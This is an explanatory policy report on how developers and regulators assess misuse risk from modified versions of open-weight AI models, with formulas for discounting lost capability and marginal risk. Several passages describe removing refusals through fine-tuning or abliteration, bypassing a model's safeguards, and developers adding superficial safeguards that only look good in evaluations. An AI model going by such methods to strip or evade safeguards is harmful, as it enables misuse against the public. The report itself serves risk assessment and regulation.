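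Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a company may run tests without publishing them. They also chose models for their survey by downloads, which brought in some small ones and left out Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the rivals OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the makers of popular models publish than of how carefully anyone tests the most capable ones.

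It also leaves out every model released since October 2025. Tse and colleagues still cite OpenAI's study in their November 2026 framework as their example of tuning an open model for biological and cyber misuse. This suggests such tests remain uncommon, although other developers may have published some.

Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations. They also point out that simple changes, such as a little fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning, can make a model more capable than its developer advertised.

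### Advice from safety organisations

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, names full-access audits and filtering harmful material out of training data as the two most important techniques for managing these risks. In a full-access audit, the auditors have the model's weights, so they can fine-tune it as an attacker would. Auditors who can only send prompts can't find out how the model would behave after such changes. The institute calls worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Its ranking of techniques is the best guess of researchers on its safeguards team, and developers are not required to follow it.

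Tse and colleagues give more detailed advice about the distribution of variants that developers should consider. They say a worst-case analysis should cover fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and the insertion of backdoors. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, pruning deletes some of its weights, and distillation trains another model on its outputs. Merging matters because testing fine-tuned models one at a time would miss abilities that an attacker could recover by combining several.

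The framework sorts models into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone, which allows full release, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and possible later versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access to it. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only parts of society other than the developer can respond.

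Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI and publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how strict the accepted standards become. Its GLM-4.5 was one of the nine models in Casper and colleagues' survey whose reports didn't mention tampering tests. According to the framework, Z.AI released the later GLM-5.3 in stages, letting vetted security partners test it first and publishing the weights last. This account relies on Z.AI's own statement and doesn't specify whether the partners tried fine-tuning attacks.

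These documents all call for worst-case tests, but they are not independent of one another. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Casper gave feedback on Tse and colleagues' framework.

### Who is responsible for a derivative under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Open-source models get some exemptions from the ordinary duties, but not if they have systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

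OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would probably fall below that threshold. Its reported 2.1 million chip-hours, at an assumed 400 trillion operations per second per chip, come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Act may therefore not presume systemic risk for the model OpenAI used in the best-known worst-case test. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

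Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification reaches one-third of the computation used to train the original. Since modifiers may not know how much computation the original used, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

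Most derivatives made for misuse would fall far below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack on filtered models would have needed about 600 times as much data to reach it, and abliteration requires hardly any training. Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study might stay below it, because a third of the chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.4 million at two dollars an hour.

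The threshold protects the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes from paperwork they couldn't manage, and criminals would be unlikely to register as providers even if the rules required it. But it means that any assessment of derivatives made for misuse has to come from the original model's developer.

It is less clear whether that developer must consider derivatives made by others. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats all later development by the original provider, including merging and compression, as part of the same model, but says different considerations apply when someone else modifies it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

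### What the EU code asks providers to test

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. It includes safety measures for models with systemic risk, and defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, versions of these with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A provider therefore can't assess only the version that refuses harmful requests.

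The code most clearly requires tests of modified models in its rules on safeguards. Providers must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as adversarial fine-tuning, taking into account how they will distribute the model. They must also test the safeguards against such attacks, and test more thoroughly the more their case for safety depends on the safeguards. For an open-weight release that relies on trained refusals, this should mean removing the refusals and measuring what the model can then do.

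Second, testers must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, using methods that can include fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. If a provider's own risk scenario includes a professional team that retrains the model, testing it with ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough. Testers should also get enough engineering support to find and fix refusals and software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

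These duties continue after a provider publishes the weights. Providers have to watch for signs that the risk is no longer acceptable, and the code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, where many derivatives of open models appear. They must update their risk report if its conclusions no longer hold. The code also expects them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk becomes unacceptable, but a recall can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

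The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral AI among the code's signatories. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Meta are not on the list, which the Commission updates as it confirms signatures. Providers that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

### California and New York

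California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and then fine-tuned with another 0.2 × 10²⁶ would therefore be covered.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law has four main duties, which require certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to a state agency, and report critical safety incidents. As Mayer Brown describes them, none of these duties specifically requires testing modified models. A developer could include such tests in its framework or risk assessments, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk gives some reason to do so. The definition covers foreseeable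 and material risks, such as the risk that a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals.

The rules on incidents do mention modification. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a definition that includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it results in death or bodily injury. That wording fits stolen weights better than open ones, because a developer that lets anyone change its model has arguably authorised the change. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a separate ground for a report, so a disaster caused by a modified version of an open model might still qualify, but the report would come too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

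New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A requirement to publish a framework does not by itself specify how to estimate what derivatives can do. When RAISE was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under such a standard, a dispute over a misuse derivative could depend on who made it, regardless of its capabilities.

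### Room for a capability discount

None of these documents sets a figure for lost ability or a method of calculating one, but some restrict how an assessor can use such a figure.

| Document | Legal force | Tests of modified models | Capability discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | None | Calls for them | Ignored |
| UK AI Security Institute's advice | None | Calls for them | Ignored |
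| Tse and colleagues' framework | None | Calls for them, with a list of changes | Forbidden in effect if based on typical derivatives |
| EU guidelines | Not binding, but guide enforcement | Left to the code | Ignored, though a provider may show that the original is weak |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Required where safety depends on safeguards that an attacker could remove | Permitted in effect if measured, hard to justify if assumed |
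| SB 53, as Mayer Brown summarises it | Binding | Not among the four main duties | Ignored |

Tse and colleagues leave the least room to discount risk for lost capability. They ask for an estimate of the most that the weights make possible, so the average loss among published derivatives doesn't affect the result. They also recommend the opposite of a discount, which is to treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model. For example, if a closed model crossed the threshold at a score of 70, an open one might cross it at 60.

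The EU code is more flexible, because providers must estimate how likely harm is as well as how severe it would be. If realistic attackers could produce only a weakened derivative, a provider could test that derivative and use its score. Lowering the estimate without such a test would be much harder to defend. The code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, tests that understate a model's ability, and attackers getting around safeguards, all of which are reasons to raise an estimate.

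The code's closest provision to a discount is its lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. A model can qualify if it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and has no known difference, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. A specialist model that had lost general ability might meet the first condition. A refusal-removed version of a capable model would probably fail the second, however much its mathematics scores had fallen. The rule also compares one specific model with another, so it doesn't justify lowering the risk estimate for an original model on the grounds that its derivatives are weak on average.

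The Commission's guidelines let a provider use benchmark results to argue that its model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, but the provider can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to safeguards. That restriction would presumably also apply to a safeguard designed to ruin the model when someone fine-tunes it. The provider could still count such a safeguard as a way of reducing the risk if it worked in testing.

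### Cost and overstatement

Thorough worst-case testing is expensive. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive tests computationally prohibitive, because even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, length and training method. Hossain and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials to cover 21 small models. Many developers could not afford to repeat such a search on a model with a trillion weights, and strictly requiring it could mean that only the richest companies release open models.

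Testing costs much less if the assessor looks for one strong attack instead of trying to map them all. Casper and colleagues note that even a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although a very large model would cost more. A developer could start by removing refusals and adding a browser, the cheap steps that helped most in OpenAI's biology tests, and pay for further training only if the results came close to a danger threshold.

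Tse and colleagues also recommend reserving the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and they consider simplified evaluation enough for models well below the frontier. After a material change to a model, they ask developers to retest only the parts affected by the change. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a frontier model.

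Critics can also object that worst-case tests overstate the risk, since few attackers have the money, data and skill that the testers assume. Tse and colleagues partly agree, noting that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A test that assumes the abilities of OpenAI's research staff would be a poor guide to what a lone amateur could do.

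The rarity of capable attackers is a reason to lower the estimated probability of an attack, but it doesn't make the best derivative weaker or stop its maker from sharing it. The EU code's standard helps here because it requires testers to match the attackers in a specific scenario and doesn't require them to assume unlimited resources.

The objection is stronger if an assessor counts the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues support a lower threshold for open models partly because more people can modify them. Suppose the threshold for a closed model is 70, the released open model scores 60, and its highest-scoring derivative tested scores 68. An assessor who lowers the threshold to 65 to allow for modification, and then compares it with the derivative's 68, has counted the effect of modification on capability twice. The developer's inability to monitor users or withdraw the model could still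 justify a lower threshold, but the assessor should give that reason separately.

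## How to count lost ability in a risk estimate

There is no official method for calculating a capability discount, so assessors have to choose one. The result depends mostly on which derivatives they include. The same five test scores can give a discount of 21 percent or of less than 2 percent.

### Typical and best derivatives

For casual misuse, the useful quantity is the average score of the derivatives that people actually use:

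D(typical) = 1 − (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / *s*₀

Here *s*₀ is the original model's score on a test of some dangerous skill, with refusals left out. There are *n* derivatives, and *s*ᵢ is the score of derivative *i* on the same test. The weight *w*ᵢ is the share of misuse that involves derivative *i*, and the weights add up to 1. A result of 0.2 means the derivatives have lost a fifth of the original's score.

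A capable attacker will look for the best derivative within reach:

D(best) = 1 − max(*s*ᵢ for which *c*ᵢ ≤ *B*) / *s*₀

Here, *c*ᵢ is the cost of getting derivative *i*, *B* is the attacker's budget, and "max" picks the highest score among the derivatives the attacker can afford, including those nobody has made yet. The result is negative if the best of these derivatives scores higher than the original.

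Suppose an original model scores 60 and has five published derivatives.

| Score | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5% |
| 42 | 10% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 55 | 30% |
| 59 | 40% |

The plain mean of the five scores is 47.2, which gives a discount of 21 percent. Weighting each score by its share of downloads raises the mean to 53.3 and cuts the discount to 11 percent. The best derivative scores 59, so the discount for a capable attacker is 1.7 percent. For casual misuse, the weighted mean is more suitable than the plain mean, although download counts are rough.

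An attacker's budget matters most before anyone has published a good derivative. If the five derivatives didn't exist yet, and making them would cost $10, $100, $500, $2,000 and $20,000, from worst to best, an attacker with $1,000 could make one that scores at most 50, a discount of 17 percent. Once someone else publishes the best one, the same attacker can download it almost for free, and the discount falls to 1.7 percent.

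Developers rarely state a budget that would fit into this formula. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Only the description from the AI company Magic includes a sum of money. Its malicious actor has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which is too vague for an assessor to decide whether to try one training run or a thousand.

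Merging and similar repairs shrink the discount further. If interpolation reversed 76 percent of each loss, as it did on average in Abro and Tahir's tests, the plain-mean discount would fall from 21 to about 5 percent and the best-derivative discount from 1.7 to 0.4 percent. Interpolation might also restore some refusals, and it doesn't work for every model.

Using both the original model and its derivative could remove the discount for lost ability altogether. Suppose the original can answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and the best derivative lost five of those answers but gained four new ones, for a score of 59. If the original refuses only two of the five lost questions, a user can send it the other three and get 62 answers right, more than with either model alone. This assumes that the user knows which model to trust on each question.

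The best-derivative formula tends to overstate ability because the highest score is usually partly luck. If an assessor tests 100 derivatives on 100 questions each, and every one would average 50 in the long run, the highest score will typically be about 62, which would appear to beat the original's 60. Retesting the top scorer on new questions removes this error. The search can also miss the best derivative, which retesting would not reveal.

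A drop in a capability score doesn't reduce risk by the same proportion. If an attack needs the skill of a model that scores 58, a fall from 60 to 59 doesn't prevent it, but a fall to 55 does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, whereas older industries set limits on the likelihood of harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

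Trials with people come closer to measuring risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a March 2026 study in which novices with access to several leading language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Repeating the trial with an original model and its fine-tuned derivative would show how much the lost ability matters to a user. It might matter more to a novice than to an expert, who can spot a damaged model's mistakes.

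### Small losses in long tasks

The best argument for a discount comes from long tasks, where small losses can add up. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ends the attempt, the chance of success is:

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A model that is 98 percent reliable at each step completes a 30-step task 55 percent of the time, but at 95 percent reliability it completes the task only 21 percent of the time. Losing three percentage points of reliability per step removes about 60 percent of the successes, so an assessor who took only 3 percent off the risk estimate would badly overstate what the derivative could do.

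Zabihi and Pelaseyed's results leave it unclear whether removing a model's refusals reduces its ability. A GLM model with its refusals removed solved 22 percent fewer CyberGym tasks than the original in an outside provider's runs, but it solved more than the original in Zabihi and Pelaseyed's own runs.

The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, that all steps are equally hard, and that the model never repairs a mistake. If both models repaired half of their mistakes, the original's success rate would rise from 55 to 74 percent and the derivative's from 21 to 47 percent. But fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to notice mistakes. A derivative that repaired only a fifth of its mistakes would succeed 29 percent of the time.

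Tests on simulated networks give some idea of how real models fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on a network called The Last Ones, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

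A capability discount should depend on why the model failed before fine-tuning. If it lacked a single skill, forgetting in other areas would hinder an attacker little, and training on that skill might even help. If it couldn't keep a plan going, careless fine-tuning would probably make that problem worse.

Test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 allow a rough check on the formula. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. A model that was 95.8 percent reliable at every step would also average 17 steps but would finish about 25 percent of the time.

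The lower completion rate could mean that the later steps are harder. TechInformed reports that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. But ten attempts are too few to tell, because a model with a 25 percent chance of finishing each attempt would finish at most one of the ten nearly a quarter of the time.

A better test would run the original model and the derivative on tasks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, all of similar difficulty per step. If the formula is right, each doubling of the length squares the success rate, so 80 percent at ten steps becomes 64 percent at 20 and 41 percent at 40. A steeper fall would suggest that early mistakes cause later ones. The assessor could also start the derivative halfway through a task, with the earlier steps already done correctly. If it did better from there than when it had reached the same point by itself, its own earlier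 work was probably hurting its performance.

Even if small losses compound, an attacker can often try again. A derivative that succeeds 21 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, close to the original model's 55 percent chance in a single attempt. Extra attempts can also be cheap. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed model Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time.

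The case for a discount is therefore strongest where a failed attempt would expose the attacker, as in an intrusion into a well-defended network.

### How long a discount lasts

A loss of capability can also be expressed as time. If derivatives lose *d* points and the best open-weight models gain *g* points a month, a new release will make up the loss in about *d*/*g* months. For example, at a gain of two points a month, a six-point loss takes about three months to make up.

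AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

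If this gap holds, then within about half a year open-weight models will be able to do whatever closed models can do today. Losing capability in fine-tuning therefore only delays the danger from misuse derivatives, until an open-weight release is strong enough to be dangerous despite the loss.

The delay can be short, as Kimi K3 shows. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July and has since published them. The table compares the two models in the tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran.

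| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

A derivative of Kimi K3 could have lost a quarter of its exploit-writing score, or about a third of its progress on the simulated network, and still matched an undamaged GLM-5.2. Suppose that in June an assessor took 21 percent off GLM-5.2's score of 24 to estimate that its derivatives would score about 19. After about six weeks of progress, the same discount applied to Kimi K3 gives 25, which is more than GLM-5.2 scored with no discount.

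One pair of models doesn't establish a rate, and the next jump could take longer. Kimi K3 also failed at the hardest part of the exploit test, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in all 41 tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack path that its designers had built in. The agencies tested the original Kimi K3, so they did not measure how much ability a derivative would lose.

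Newer figures put the gap at the upper end of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

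The best closed models had reached 171 by October, 14 points above GPT-5.4, a gain of about two points a month. Epoch AI's general index implies a similar rate, since an average gap of eight points in early 2026 corresponded to four months. If open-weight models keep improving at that rate, a derivative that has lost four points on such an index is about two months behind its original.

Attackers also may not need to alter GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and they compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of the company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. GLM-5.3 scores five points below that model on Epoch AI's index.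 The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open-weight model could match this in the first half of 2027 if the gap stays at four to seven months. But AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

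### Marginal and absolute risk

The release of Kimi K3 gave attackers a better model to use than GLM-5.2's derivatives. This raised the total danger without making those derivatives any more dangerous, and GLM-5.2's contribution to the total probably fell. A risk estimate has to treat the total danger and one model's contribution to it as separate quantities.

The total is the absolute risk, and one model's contribution is its marginal risk:

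marginal risk of model *m* = *R*(*A* + *m*) − *R*(*A*)

*R* is the expected harm over some period, such as a year, and *A* is the set of tools that attackers already have. If *m* doesn't let attackers do anything they couldn't already do, its marginal risk is zero, however high *R*(*A*) is.

A capability discount can distort the comparison between a new open-weight model and the best one already available if the assessor applies it to only one of them. Suppose the available model scores 55 without refusals and the new one scores 60, five points more. An assessor who takes 21 percent off only the new model's score gets 47 and concludes that it adds nothing. But the older model's derivatives have probably lost ability too. With the same discount on both, the scores are 47 and 43, and the new model adds about four points. A discount that affects all open-weight models equally therefore changes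 marginal risk very little.

The choice of baseline can change the estimate even more. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, and the company's own previous model. Some companies also compare their models with competitors' and allow themselves weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models.

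A baseline that moves up with every release can hide the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Suppose an assessor approves any open-weight model that scores no more than three points above the best one already available, and that catastrophic misuse becomes feasible at a score of 75. If that best model scores 60, five approved releases can raise the top score to 75. An assessor who kept the original baseline of 60 would have seen increases of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points.

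A one-sided discount makes this much worse. If the assessor takes 21 percent off each new model's score but nothing off the baseline's, a model that scores 76 counts as about 60. It appears to add nothing, although it is already past the danger point.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges a similar problem of "risk creep", but its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also raises the concern that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

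Marginal risk is still worth using, because blocking a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and GovAI notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. But every developer can use the same argument to excuse its own model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking, and gives the example of three developers who each pose an independent 80 percent risk. If the risk is of a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2 percent. If any one of them were removed, the chance would still be 96 percent, so each could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

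*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, such as additional deaths, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. It also warns against counting models that competitors are expected to release. If every company did so, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

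Assessors have an extra reason to report absolute risk when a model's weights are open. A baseline that includes closed models can fall, because their developers can improve the safeguards or withdraw the models, whereas an open-weight model stays available. A release that added no risk above the baseline at first could therefore add a great deal later. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative rise in capability has changed the threshold for release.

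### What to report

An assessor should publish the scores behind a discount so that readers can calculate it for the attacker they have in mind. The table shows what this might look like for an invented model.

| | Short test (500 questions) | Long task (30 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, refusals excluded | 60% | 17 successes |
| Best derivative found, retested | 59% | 12 successes |
| Best open-weight model already available, refusals excluded | 55% | 13 successes |

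The report should include the original model's score even if the derivative's is lower, because an attacker can use the original for anything it doesn't refuse. The third row lets readers work out marginal risk. The report should also give the score of a model from a fixed earlier date beside that row, so that readers can see the cumulative rise.

The report should state how much money, staff time and training data went into finding the best derivative, how many attempts the assessor made, and which methods they tried. A score of 59 means something quite different after one afternoon of LoRA training than after a million-dollar search. The report should also state whether the assessor tried merging, or used the derivative and the original together.

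The long-task results are weaker support for a discount than they appear, because each model made only 30 attempts. In the table, the derivative succeeded 29 percent less often than the original. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 42 percentage points to a gain of about 8, so the data are compatible with severe damage or none.

More attempts would narrow the interval, and they need not be expensive. An assessor needs about 30 attempts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 55 to 21 percent. AISI estimates that a full attempt on one of its networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 60 attempts, enough for two models, would cost less than $3,000. Detecting a fall from 55 to 45 percent would take about 390 attempts per model and cost around $36,000 in total. Until an assessor has enough attempts to show a loss, it is safer to leave the discount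 out.

To show whether the search missed a better derivative, the assessor can report how the best score rose as the search went on. More attempts won't show this. If the best score reached 58 after ten training runs and 59 after forty, more searching with the same methods would probably add little. If it rose from 40 to 50 to 59 and was still climbing when the money ran out, the true best derivative probably scores above 59, and the assessor should say so in the report.
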